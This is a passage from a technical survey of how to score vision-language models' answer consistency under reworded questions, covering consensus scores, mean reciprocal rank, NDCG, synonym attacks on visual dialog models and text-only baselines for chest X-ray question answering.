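Several other scores combine correctness across wordings. The table gives their values for A and B, with right answers scored as 1 and wrong ones as 0.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy: share of items right on every wording | 60% | 0% |
| Lowest accuracy on any one wording | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy drop from W1 to the rewordings | 0 | 0 |
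| Mean absolute deviation within items | 0 | 0.45 |
| Coefficient of variation within items | 0%, but undefined for items 4 and 5 | 83% |

Worst-case accuracy takes the worst result for each item and averages these over items. It is the same as CS(n), the consensus score for all n wordings. Some people use "worst case" for the lowest accuracy on any single wording, which is a much less strict test. B fails on different items under each wording, but no wording has especially low accuracy, so its lowest accuracy is as high as A's.

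#### Option sets in DARE

Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, in *DARE* (2025), report worst-case accuracy for multiple-choice questions about images. Their benchmark covers counting, the order and position of objects, common sense, culture, and details that VLMs had described wrongly. It varies four things:

- the instruction that precedes the question, with three versions;
- the set of answer options, with three sets for each question;
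- the output format, such as a plain letter or the structured data format JSON;
- the number of right options, from none to all four.

A model gets credit for a question only if it picks the right option in all three option sets. Compared with accuracy on a single set, the largest drop was 34.2 points, for Gemini 1.5 Flash on culture questions. The largest drop on counting questions was 33.6 points, for LLaVA 1.6. The right answer to a counting question is the same number in every set, and only its phrasing changes, as in "3" and "there are 3".

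A model can have the same accuracy on each option set and still get few questions right on all three, so these drops don't mean that average accuracy fell. The last column of the next table therefore gives the score that independent errors would produce, which is the single-set accuracy cubed. Adding the published drops back to the worst-case scores gives the single-set accuracies.

| Model and questions | How testers read the answer | One set | All three sets | If errors were independent |
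|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, counting | letter probabilities | 45.2% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, culture | generated text | 75.3% | 41.1% | 42.7% |
| Idefics2, culture | generated text | 84.4% | 51.7% | 60.1% |
| Idefics2, culture | letter probabilities | 84.8% | 83.1% | 61.0% |

LLaVA's success on one option set said almost nothing about its success on another set for the same question. Idefics2 is a striking case of equal accuracy hiding different behaviour. Its accuracy on one set was about 84% or 85% whichever way testers read the answer, but its worst-case accuracy was 83% with letter probabilities and 52% with generated text. (The culture comparisons are rough, because the single-set test had 223 questions and the three-set test had 178.)

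Worst-case accuracy can also require more than consistency. Outside the counting questions, the right option may state a different fact in each set. If the question is where a spoon is, the right option may give its position relative to a cup in one set and relative to a plate in another. A model that picks the right option in the first set but not the second fails the question without contradicting itself.

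Sterz and colleagues report the standard deviation of accuracy across the three instructions. It reached about 20 points for LLaVA 1.6 on counting questions with JSON output, so the instruction can change accuracy a lot. But a standard deviation of zero wouldn't show that the instruction never affects the answers. B's standard deviation is zero too, because its accuracy is 60% on every wording.

The other two kinds of variation partly test separate skills. Idefics2 scored 0% in every category when it had to answer in JSON, because it failed to produce the format. On counting questions with no right option, LLaVA 1.6 scored 0% when it answered in text. It seems to have answered as if one option had to be right. These are older models, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

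#### Accuracy drops

An accuracy drop is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on their variants. BAN's drop on VQA-Rephrasings, for example, is 9.1 points. R_score is a robustness score based on such drops. To compute it, the tester adds related questions to the original as noise, graded by how closely they relate to it, and measures how much accuracy falls.

A drop is easy to compute and shows which variants are harder for the model overall, but it misses changes that cancel out, as B's do. The noise in R_score also tests something different from rewording, because the original question stays in place and the model has to ignore the questions around it, or may even benefit from them.

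#### Spread within items

Measures of spread start from the scores within each item, so gains on one item can't cancel losses on another. Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *Knowing or Guessing?* (2025), use two of them for RoMed, a dataset of 144,000 medical questions built from three existing VQA datasets. GPT-4o wrote variants that change single words, the sentence structure or the meaning-level formulation, with help from two medical models. For the N questions in a group, with values xᵢ, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the measures are

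mean absolute deviation (MAD) = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − μ|,

coefficient of variation (CV) = σ/μ × 100%.

Jiang and colleagues define xᵢ as the model's answer to question i, but they don't explain how to turn an answer such as "left lung" into a number. The natural choice is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If p is the share of right answers in the group, MAD is 2p(1 − p) and CV is √((1 − p)/p). B's items with three right answers out of four have a MAD of 0.375 and a CV of 58%, and those with two have a MAD of 0.5 and a CV of 100%.

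Under this reading, MAD is zero whether an item is always right or always wrong. CV is undefined for items that are always wrong, because the mean is zero. It also depends on accuracy, not just spread. An item with one right answer out of four has the same standard deviation as an item with three, but their CVs are 173% and 58%. A model can therefore improve its CV by becoming more accurate without becoming steadier.

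However, the published values don't fit this reading. For scores between 0 and 1, MAD can be at most 50%, but Jiang and colleagues report values up to 58.6%. Their measure must use a different scale, so its values are hard to interpret except when compared with each other within the study.

They trained versions of LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, on question variants with a contrastive loss similar to Kant and colleagues'. They tested the version built on the language model Phi-2 on the RoMed questions derived from the radiology dataset RAD-VQA. Its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 63.9% to 81.4%, its MAD fell from 55.8 to 40.4 and its CV fell from 77.8 to 63.3. The paper reports a 50% improvement in consistency, but neither measure fell by more than 30% on any part of RoMed. Part of the fall in CV may come from the higher accuracy rather than from steadier answers.

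### When all-or-nothing scoring is too harsh

When k equals the number of wordings, an item with three right answers out of four scores zero, the same as an item with none. A single faulty variant or badly parsed reply can therefore reduce an item's score to zero. In the earlier example, where each item has three rewordings and 7% of the rewordings are invalid, a perfect model's CS(4) could fall to 80%, but its CS(2) only to 90%. A lower k is therefore safer when the tester hasn't checked every variant.

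Using many variants causes a similar problem even if all are valid. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each wording would have a worst-case accuracy of 60% with ten wordings and 36% with twenty. Someone who saw only the 36% might think the model was poor. CS(2) would be about 90% in both tests.

The best k also depends on how people will use the model. CS(1) is the relevant score for a person who asks once. When two doctors ask about the same X-ray in their own words, CS(2) estimates the chance that both get the right answer, if the test wordings resemble theirs. A high k is appropriate when a single wrong answer does serious damage, such as when a program asks the same safety question in several ways and acts as soon as one reply is "yes".

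## Measuring where the right answer ranks

Accuracy and the consensus score treat all wrong answers alike, whether the model ranked the right answer second or last. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) distinguishes these cases. If the right answer is in place r of a model's ranking of the candidates, its reciprocal rank is 1/r. First place therefore scores 1, second place 0.5, third place 0.33 and fourth place 0.25. MRR is the average over N questions:

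MRR = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ.

The score was already in use for systems that search text for answers. *Reciprocal Rank*, a slide from NIST, the US standards institute that organised tests of such systems, defines a question's score as 0 if the system returns no right answer. It also notes that a question had only six possible scores, which fits systems that return up to five answers (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 0).

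When a vision-language model ranks a fixed list that contains the right answer, the reciprocal rank is always above zero. If the tester instead builds the ranking from the model's repeated answers, the reciprocal rank is zero when the right answer never appears.

### How much MRR can add to accuracy

Let a be a model's accuracy, and let q be the average reciprocal rank of the right answer on the questions that the model gets wrong. Every question it gets right contributes 1, so

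MRR = a + (1 − a)q.

On a missed question, the right answer is at best second and at worst last among the m candidates. The value of q therefore lies between 1/m and 1/2, which gives the limits

a + (1 − a)/m ≤ MRR ≤ a + (1 − a)/2.

With two candidates, the limits coincide and MRR is always (1 + a)/2, where a is accuracy. For yes/no questions, MRR therefore gives the same information as accuracy, on a scale that makes the score look better. A model with 80% accuracy has an MRR of 0.90.

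MRR adds the most information when the list is long and the model is often wrong. With 100 candidates and 50% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 0.505 to 0.75. With four candidates and 60% accuracy, the range is 0.70 to 0.80. At 95% accuracy, that range shrinks to between 0.963 and 0.975, so only a large test could detect a difference. Diaz (2023), in *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, calls reciprocal rank "brittle" for telling systems apart, especially modern systems with high precision.

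The number of candidates also determines what a model can score by luck. If a model ranks m candidates at random, the right answer is equally likely to be in any place, and its expected reciprocal rank is

(1/m)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) = H_m / m,

where H_m is called the m-th harmonic number. If a model has some accuracy a but orders the candidates at random whenever it is wrong, the right answer is equally likely to be in any place from 2 to m, and the expected value of q is (H_m − 1)/(m − 1).

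| Candidates | Accuracy of a random ranking | MRR of a random ranking | q if the order is random on missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 18 | 5.6% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

An MRR of 0.52 is no better than random ranking on four-option questions but far better than random with 100 candidates, so scores from tests with different numbers of candidates are not comparable.

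A reader who has both accuracy and MRR can solve the first formula for q:

q = (MRR − a) / (1 − a).

This is often more useful than MRR because it leaves out the questions that accuracy already covers. For example, *Enhancing Visual Question Answering through Ranking-Based Hybrid Training and Multimodal Fusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes RankVQA, a VQA model trained with a penalty for wrong answers that score higher than the right one or almost as high. On VQA v2.0, RankVQA's reported accuracy is 71.5% and its MRR is 0.75, compared with 66.2% and 0.68 for the older model BUTD. The values of q are about 0.12 for RankVQA and 0.05 for BUTD, so the right answer also ranked higher on the questions RankVQA missed than on those BUTD missed.

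Both values are surprisingly low, however. VQA v2.0 contains many yes/no questions, and when a model misses one, the right answer should usually rank second and score 0.5. Rounding could shift either value by only about 0.02, so it doesn't explain the low values. Chen and colleagues report these scores for unchanged questions, so the scores are not evidence about rewording.

### The less stable model gets the higher MRR

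In the running example, both models have 60% accuracy. When A is wrong, it ranks the right answer fourth of four, and when B is wrong, it ranks the right answer second. On each wording, their scores are

MRR of A = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.70,

MRR of B = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.80.

Model A has the lowest mean reciprocal rank possible for its accuracy, and model B has the highest. If the models ordered the remaining candidates at random whenever their first choice was wrong, the expected mean reciprocal rank would be 0.74.

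B gets the higher score even though it changes its answer to every item and A never changes its answer. MRR is working as intended here, because it gives credit for ranking the right answer near the top even when it isn't first. B is better for a person who reads the top two candidates, since its top two always include the right answer and A's include it on only three items out of five.

Comparing MRR before and after rewording doesn't reveal B's inconsistency either. Under every wording, B ranks the right answer first for three questions and second for two, so its MRR is 0.80. Gains on some questions cancel losses on others, as they did with accuracy.

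To measure stability, the tester has to compare ranks within each item before averaging. One way is to take the absolute change in reciprocal rank between the original wording and each variant:

mean absolute change = average of |1/r(variant) − 1/r(original)|.

A scores 0. The right answer moves between first and second place in eight of B's 15 comparisons, and each move changes the reciprocal rank by 0.5, so B scores 8 × 0.5 / 15 = 0.27.

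The mean absolute change in reciprocal rank is at least as large as the size of the change in MRR, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in MRR but not in the mean absolute change. If a paper reports that MRR fell by 0.09 under rewording, the reciprocal rank changed by an average of at least 0.09 per question, and possibly by much more.

Like MRR, this measure follows only the right answer. A model could reorder all the wrong candidates without any effect on it. A rank correlation compares the two complete rankings instead, and it needs no reference answers. A common version, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of candidates and counts whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

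τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a model ranks coat, jersey, apron, swimsuit under one wording and jersey, coat, apron, swimsuit under another. Five of the six pairs keep their order and one flips, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If B's rankings only ever change by swapping the top two candidates, its average tau between the original and the variants is 0.82, compared with 1 for A if it keeps its whole ranking.

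Tau gives every pair the same weight, so it is a poor measure of whether the answer changed. Swapping apron and swimsuit at the bottom of the list would also give 0.67, although the model's answer would stay the same. The problem grows with the number of candidates. With 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs, so swapping the top two changes the model's answer but leaves tau at 0.9996. For long lists, the tester can compute tau on a short set of plausible candidates, chosen in advance, and report it with the flip rate.

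### Synonym attacks on visual dialog models

Yu and Rieser (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, measured how MRR changes when questions are reworded. Visual dialog is a version of VQA in which each question belongs to a conversation about an image. The model receives the image, a caption, the earlier questions and answers, and the new question, then ranks 100 candidate answers by probability. One candidate, the reply a person gave, counts as right. Yu and Rieser tested ten models on a validation set of 2,064 dialogs.

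They changed one word per question on average, with a search for the worst case:

1. Delete each word in turn and see how much the model's prediction changes. Words such as "is" and "what" are exempt.
2. Replace the most influential word with a similar one that has the same part of speech, and keep the new question only if its embedding is close enough to the original's.
3. Try further replacements until the model's first choice is no longer the reference answer.

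Two programs supplied the replacement words. BertAttack uses the language model BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence, while TextFooler looks up words with similar embeddings without considering the context. TextFooler sometimes produced nonsense, such as "Is it a loft screen?" for "Is it a flat screen?", so the BertAttack results are the better test of rewording.

The table shows the BertAttack results. R@1, or recall at 1, is accuracy, the share of questions for which the right answer ranks first. The last column, q, is calculated from the other two. The models whose names begin with MCA are variants of one design. MCA-I receives no conversation, MCA-H receives no image, and the other three receive both but combine them differently.

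| Model | R@1, before → after | MRR, before → after | q, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCA-I | 46.6 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 47.7 | 0.25 → 0.15 |
| MCA-H | 45.9 → 40.0 | 60.0 → 51.1 | 0.26 → 0.19 |
| MCA-I-HGQ | 50.8 → 45.6 | 64.3 → 55.6 | 0.27 → 0.18 |
| MCA-I-VGH | 48.6 → 43.3 | 62.2 → 53.3 | 0.26 → 0.18 |
| MCA-I-H | 50.0 → 45.2 | 63.8 → 54.6 | 0.28 → 0.17 |
| RvA | 49.9 → 43.9 | 64.2 → 54.5 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
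| P1 | 48.8 → 43.5 | 62.9 → 54.1 | 0.28 → 0.19 |
| P1+P2 | 41.9 → 37.1 | 54.0 → 46.2 | 0.21 → 0.14 |
| SLG | 49.1 → 43.9 | 63.4 → 55.0 | 0.28 → 0.20 |
| SLG+KT | 48.7 → 42.6 | 59.9 → 50.3 | 0.22 → 0.13 |

MCA-I and MCA-H had the same MRR before the attack, but MCA-I lost 12.3 points and MCA-H lost 8.9. MRR on the original questions therefore couldn't have predicted which model was more sensitive to a changed word. Yu and Rieser conclude that access to the conversation makes a model more robust, but P1, which like MCA-I doesn't use the conversation, was about as robust as the models that do.

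#### The right answer also sank on missed questions

MCA-I-H lost 4.8 points of R@1 and 9.2 points of MRR. Yu and Rieser print these as relative falls of 9.6% and 14.4%, and both percentages are correct. (Of the 40 percentages they give for R@1 and MRR under the two attacks, one is wrong. MCA-I's MRR fell from 60.0 to 47.1 under TextFooler, which is 21.5%, not 20.5%.)

Right answers dropping out of first place can't explain all of the fall in MRR. When a right answer drops from first place to last, the question's reciprocal rank falls by 0.99. If 4.8% of questions lost first place and none gained it, they would account for at most 4.8 of the 9.2 points. At least 4.4 points would have to come from questions the model was already getting wrong.

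The decline in q, the average reciprocal rank on missed questions, also reflects this. For MCA-I-H, q fell from 0.28 to 0.17, equivalent to the right answer always ranking about 3.6th before the drop and about 5.8th after it. Across all ten models, q fell by 29% to 39% but stayed well above 0.04, the value for a random order, so the models still ranked the right answer better than chance when they missed it.

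Yu and Rieser also report R@5 and R@10, the shares of questions with the right answer in the top five and top ten. Subtracting R@5 from R@10 gives the share of questions for which MCA-I-H ranked the right answer sixth to tenth.

| Place of the right answer | Before | After BertAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| 2 to 5 | 31.4% | 24.3% |
| 6 to 10 | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| 11 to 100 | 9.2% | 20.0% |

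The share of right answers ranked outside the top ten more than doubled, from 9.2% to 20.0%. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this larger change, because accuracy fell by only about five points.

Many of the word changes were minor. In a sample of 198 attacked questions, 35% of the changes were between British and American English and another 20% were between singular and plural. When "What color is the plane?" became "What colour is the plane?", MCA-I-H's first choice changed from "White" to "Not sure".

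#### What the search does to these figures

The drops are worst-case results, because the search keeps trying replacements until the model fails. An ordinary rewording would turn some wrong answers into right ones, but the search does not select replacements that do this. Gains are therefore rare, and R@1 falls more than it would if Yu and Rieser had used the first acceptable synonym.

As a comparison, they attacked a randomly chosen word instead of the most influential one. MCA-I-H's R@1 then fell by 7.6% instead of 9.6%, and its MRR by 12.4% instead of 14.4%, so the choice of word made only a small difference. However, the comparison doesn't remove the whole effect of the search. The program seems to have kept trying synonyms for the random word until one worked, since it queried the model 5.2 times per question on average in both versions.

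The search also targets only first place, so any effect on lower places is incidental, and an attack can be more severe than another by R@1 but less severe by MRR. TextFooler lowered R@1 more than BertAttack did for all ten models, but it lowered MRR less for three of them. When Yu and Rieser also allowed words such as "is" and "what" to be replaced, MCA-I-H's R@1 fell by more (12.6% instead of 9.6%), but its MRR fell by less (10.3% instead of 14.4%). Yu and Rieser don't explain the reversal.

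Yu and Rieser's count of successful attacks on MCA-I-H is hard to reconcile with the table. They count 198 of 2,064, or 9.6%, but R@1 fell by only half that many points. If 9.6% of questions lost first place, another 4.8% must have gained it. The losses would lower MRR by at most 9.6 points and the gains would raise it by at least 2.4, so at least 2 points of the 9.2-point drop would have to come from questions the model missed both times. The right answer therefore sank on some missed questions, whether or not other questions gained first place.

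Some replacements changed the right answer. Three people judged each of the 198 sampled questions, and by majority vote the reference answer was still right for 86.4%. It was wrong for 8.1%, and the judges were unsure or divided about the rest. If the same proportions apply to the questions whose reference answer lost first place, more than 4 of the 4.8 points lost in R@1 come from valid rewordings. A similar estimate isn't possible for MRR, because the judges may not have seen the attacks on questions the model already got wrong.

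The ten models date from about 2019 to 2021 and were built to rank a supplied list of answers. The direct evidence on MRR under rewording is therefore older than the results on flip rates and agreement, and the size of the drops may not apply to current VLMs. A tester can still calculate q for a current model by ranking the candidates with one of the methods described earlier.

### Searching for images with more detailed captions

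In image search, the model ranks pictures for a given text, and MRR measures how high the matching picture ranks. In *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning*, Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar (2023) added details to captions, for instance changing "girl on a chair" to "little girl on a wooden chair". Their program takes these details from objects it detects in the picture, so they should be true of the picture.

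A more specific caption should make the matching picture easier to find. Ramshetty and colleagues state this as a rule that the picture should rank the same or higher, which is a metamorphic relation for ranks. Only a fall in rank violates it, whereas requiring a stable rank would also rule out a rise. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, violated the rule often enough for MRR to fall by about 15%.

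As with the synonym attacks, part of this fall comes from how the test cases were selected. When several details would fit, the program gives priority to those that make CLIP's representation of the caption less similar to its representation of the picture. Ramshetty and colleagues used the same version of CLIP to choose the details and to rank the pictures, so the captions were partly tailored to that version's weaknesses.

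One of their examples also shows a limit of MRR. After the insertion, the matching picture dropped from place 104 to place 506, but its reciprocal rank fell only from 0.010 to 0.002. A drop from first to second place would have lowered it by 0.5. This weighting makes sense for someone who looks at the first page of results, since neither 104 nor 506 is on it. But a tester who wants to know how much the wording disturbs the model's ranking will learn little from MRR about changes below the first few places.

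### When several candidates are right

A list of 100 candidate answers often contains several that mean the same thing. Yu and Rieser give the example of "yes", "yep" and "yeah". MRR counts only the answer that a person gave. If that was "yes", a model that ranks "yep" and "yeah" above it scores 0.33 without having made a mistake.

This can make a model look unstable. When "Are there any pets in the photo?" was reworded as "Are there any animals in the photo?", MCA-I-H's first choice changed from "No pets or people" to "No". The search counted this as a success, even though the two answers don't contradict each other.

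Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives credit for every acceptable answer. People first mark which candidates are correct. Let sᵢ be the share of them who accepted the candidate in place i, and let K be the number of correct candidates. Schwartz (2021), in *Ensemble of MRR and NDCG models for Visual Dialog*, defines the score as

DCG = Σ sᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to K,

NDCG = DCG / (the highest DCG that any ordering could reach).

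The logarithm reduces the credit for lower places less steeply than reciprocal rank does. Second place gets 0.63 of the credit for first place, compared with 0.5 under reciprocal rank.

Suppose the candidates are "yes", "yep", "no" and "not sure", everyone accepts both "yes" and "yep", and the person's own answer was "yes". The best possible DCG is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. Two models could rank the candidates as follows.

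| Ranking | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no, yep, not sure | 1 | 1/1.63 = 0.61 |
| yep, yes, no, not sure | 0.5 | 1.63/1.63 = 1 |

The first ranking scores higher on MRR, and the second scores higher on NDCG. The two metrics can also put real models in opposite orders. In Schwartz's comparison on the visual dialog test set, a combination of five models called 5×FGA had an MRR of 69.4 and an NDCG of 57.3, while VD-BERT had an MRR of 51.2 and an NDCG of 75.4. Much of the difference comes from their training, because VD-BERT learned from people's ratings of all the candidates and 5×FGA learned from the single human answer.

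Using NDCG instead of MRR introduces a different bias. Schwartz points out that NDCG favours vague answers such as "I don't know", which people often accept as correct. A model could therefore change its answer from "White" to "Not sure" with little drop in its NDCG score, even though "Not sure" is much less useful.

Schwartz also showed that a ranking can do well on both scores. His method puts a few candidates that are likely to include the human answer at the top, in the order given by models with high MRR, and orders the rest mainly by a model with high NDCG. It scored 70.4 on MRR and 72.2 on NDCG. This works because MRR depends mostly on the first few places, so the remaining candidates can be ordered to raise NDCG.

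Under BertAttack, MCA-I-H's NDCG fell by 5.0 points, from 59.6 to 54.6, while its MRR fell by 9.2. A smaller drop in NDCG would be expected if some of the changes were between equivalent answers, which is how Yu and Rieser interpret it. But the comparison is rough, because the two scores have different scales and people had marked all the candidates for only about 2,000 questions.

If a tester mainly wants to know whether rewording changes the meaning of the answer, it is simpler to merge equivalent candidates before ranking them. "Yes", "yep" and "yeah" become one candidate, which takes the highest place any of them reached. The tester should merge them before seeing the results and use the smaller number of candidates to calculate the chance level.

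### The dispute over averaging reciprocal ranks

NIST's slide says that reciprocal rank "averages well". Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, argues that it should not be averaged at all. ("IR" stands for information retrieval, the study of search systems.)

He gives an example with three queries. System A ranks the first relevant result 1st, 2nd and 4th, and system B ranks it 2nd every time. A has the higher MRR, 0.58 against 0.50. But a user looks through 2.33 results on average with A and only 2 with B, so B is better by this measure.

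Fuhr argues that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale, so its values show the order of results but not the distances between them. Dropping from first to second place lowers the score by 0.5, as much as dropping from second place to infinitely far down the list. In his view, nothing about a user's experience justifies treating these drops as equal, so averaging the scores is meaningless. An ordinal scale does allow a median, but medians would usually produce ties, as they do for models A and B in the running example, whose median rank is 1 on every wording.

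He recommends averaging the ranks themselves. In the running example, the mean rank is 2.2 for model A and 1.4 for model B, so the order is the same as with MRR. The order can differ in practice, as in Schwartz's table, where ReDAN has a slightly higher MRR than MReaL-BDAI (53.1 against 52.6) but a clearly worse mean rank (8.9 against 6.8). ReDAN puts the right answer first a little more often, while MReaL-BDAI puts it in the top ten more often.

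Fuhr also rejects relative changes in averages, such as the percentages that Yu and Rieser report. In his example, one system scores 0.20 and 0.50 on two queries, and another scores 0.18 and 0.54. The second system has the higher average, 0.36 against 0.35, but it scores 10% lower on the first query and 8% higher on the second, so its average relative change is −1%. Differences in points don't have this problem, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

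The information-retrieval researcher Tetsuya Sakai disagreed with Fuhr. In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, Moffat (2023) summarises the position he shares with Sakai, that any conversion of ranks into numbers is acceptable if it plausibly reflects how people use the results. On this view, the numbers don't need to be equally spaced, but the tester has to say what they stand for. If first place is worth twice as much to a user as second place and four times as much as fourth, then reciprocal rank measures value and averaging it makes sense.

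For VLMs, Sakai and Moffat's condition is more useful than a ban because the tester has to consider how people will use the answers. If a chatbot shows only its first choice, a correct answer ranked second doesn't help the user, so accuracy is the right score. If a doctor checks every suggestion on a list until one fits, the mean rank measures how many suggestions the doctor checks on average. MRR suits cases in between, where people look at a few suggestions and quickly lose interest.

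When the candidate list is long, a few badly handled questions can dominate the mean rank. If the right answer drops from first to last among 100 candidates on one question in a hundred, the mean rank rises by 0.99, almost as much as if the right answer had dropped one place on every question. A few invalid rewordings can have the same effect.

The choice of scale also affects the measure of stability. For model B, the mean absolute change is 0.27 in reciprocal rank and 0.53 in rank. Both are 0 for model A. The two measures could order other models differently, because reciprocal rank gives most weight to moves near the top, while rank gives every place the same weight. Testers can avoid the choice by reporting how often the right answer moves between bands, such as from first place to places 2 to 5. This only requires counting, which both sides of the dispute accept.

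## What a high consistency score can hide

A model that answers "yes" to every question is perfectly consistent, and if most of the right answers are "yes", its other scores are high too. In one set of chest X-ray questions discussed below, 81% of the right answers are "yes". A program that always answered "yes" without using the images would have an accuracy of 81% on that set, a consensus score CS(k) of 81% for every k, and an MRR of 0.905.

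Real models seldom answer "yes" to everything, but they may rely on subtler patterns in the text. The answers to questions about an enlarged heart, for example, are easy to guess if most patients in the dataset have one. Sadanandan and Behzadan mention a text-only model that came first on ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about medical images. In Yu and Rieser's visual dialog tests, a model that never received the image had the same MRR as one that received the image but not the conversation.

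### Removing the image and changing the right answer

A tester can check whether the image affects the model's answers by asking the same questions without it. These answers are called the text-only baseline. As with rewording, removing the image can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The tester should therefore compare the answers with and without the image for each question.

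Suppose model A from the running example gives the same five answers without the image. Its text-only accuracy is then 60%, and its perfect consistency doesn't measure how well it reads images, because the image never affected its answers.

Testers can remove an image in several ways, which aren't equivalent. If they replace it with a blank image, the right answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" is "no", and *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found that a VLM answered "no" to nearly all such questions. If they leave the image out, the model may instead guess from the question.

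A second check is to ask the same yes-or-no question about two images that require different answers, such as whether there is a dog in a picture with one and a picture without. The model passes only if it answers both correctly, so always giving the same answer scores 0%, and tossing a coin scores 25% on average. Antonym variants also change the right answer, but they do so by changing the question. Changing the image is the stricter test, because a model that ignores images must give the same answer twice and fail.

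A tester who swaps in a new image needs to know the right answer for it. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan swapped in a random other patient's X-ray, which changed 30.8% of MedGemma-4B's answers and 19.6% of the larger MedGemma-27B's. But the two patients may both have the condition or both lack it, in which case the answer should stay the same, and the paper doesn't report how many answers should have changed.

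### Consistency training on chest X-rays

*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) sorted yes/no questions into four groups by whether any rewording changed the model's answer and whether removing the image changed it.

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every wording | "Ideal" | "Dangerous" |
| Answer changes with the wording | "Fragile" | "Worst" |

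The tests covered MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad as published, along with versions trained to give similar yes/no probabilities for a question and its rewordings. The training used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a model. For MedGemma, a targeted version was trained only in layers 15 to 19, and a full version was trained in all 34 layers.

The questions came from two collections. The MIMIC-CXR set has 98 questions, about half with the answer "yes", and five rewordings of each. The PadChest set has 861 questions, and 81% of the answers are "yes". Sadanandan and Behzadan call it a "flip bank", which suggests that they selected questions with unstable answers. They could evaluate LLaVA-Rad on only 78 of the MIMIC-CXR questions and 732 of the PadChest questions.

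| Model and dataset | Flip rate | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, MIMIC-CXR | 42.9% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| MedGemma, targeted training, MIMIC-CXR | 20.4% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 58.2% | 7.1% |
| MedGemma, full training, MIMIC-CXR | 4.1% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 30.8% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained, MIMIC-CXR | 21.8% | 21.8% | 10.3% | 56.4% | 11.5% |
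| MedGemma, PadChest | 81.7% | 9.3% | 47.9% | 9.1% | 33.8% |
| MedGemma, targeted training, PadChest | 43.6% | 2.7% | 25.6% | 53.8% | 18.0% |
| MedGemma, full training, PadChest | 23.8% | 15.4% | 6.0% | 60.7% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, PadChest | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained, PadChest | 25.4% | 29.9% | 5.2% | 44.7% | 20.2% |

On MIMIC-CXR, training cut MedGemma's flip rate from 42.9% to 20.4% and 4.1%, while the "Dangerous" share rose from 25.5% to 58.2% and 78.6%. With 98 questions, each share has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. LLaVA-Rad on PadChest had the lowest flip rate in the study, 1.5%, and 98.5% of its answers were "Dangerous". Checking confidence wouldn't have exposed the "Dangerous" answers, because on PadChest they had lower entropy than the "Fragile" ones.

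Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that training for consistency can teach a model to rely on the text. LLaVA-Rad's results on MIMIC-CXR don't fit this conclusion, because training lowered both its flip rate and its "Dangerous" share.

### How often a perfect model would give the same answer without the image

A model can use the image and still give the same answer it would give without it. Suppose a model says "yes" to every question without the image and answers every question correctly with it. Its answer stays the same whenever the right answer is "yes", which is 50% of the time on balanced questions and 81% of the time on the PadChest set. These answers would all count as "Dangerous", although the model makes no mistakes when it has the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan advise testers to flag any model with more than 50% of its answers in this group, which would flag this model on PadChest.

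If a model read images perfectly, its answer with the image would match its text-only answer exactly when the text-only answer was right. The expected share of matching answers is therefore the model's text-only accuracy, which is the baseline for the observed share of unchanged answers (the "Dangerous" and "Worst" groups together).

The text-only accuracy on PadChest follows from the sizes and accuracies of the four groups, because if removing the image changes the answer to a yes/no question, exactly one of the two answers is right.

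| Model, on PadChest | Accuracy with image | Text-only accuracy (expected match) | Unchanged answers (observed match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 42.3% | 98.0% | 42.9% |
| MedGemma, targeted training | 71.7% | 98.3% | 71.8% |
| MedGemma, full training | 41.5% | 61.8% | 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 82.6% | 82.0% | 99.3% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 61.7% | 96.0% | 64.9% |

LLaVA-Rad without extra training gave the same answer with and without the image on 99.3% of questions, well above the 82.0% expected of a perfect reader. PSF-Med gives no PadChest scores for this model and marks it as strongly biased towards "yes". The model behaves much like the always-"yes" model described at the start.

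Even here, the image had some effect. Sadanandan and Behzadan used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to compare LLaVA-Rad's probabilities with and without the image. The divergence averaged 0.26 and was below 0.01 for only 0.5% of questions. The image therefore shifted the probabilities on almost every question but changed the answer on only five of the 732.

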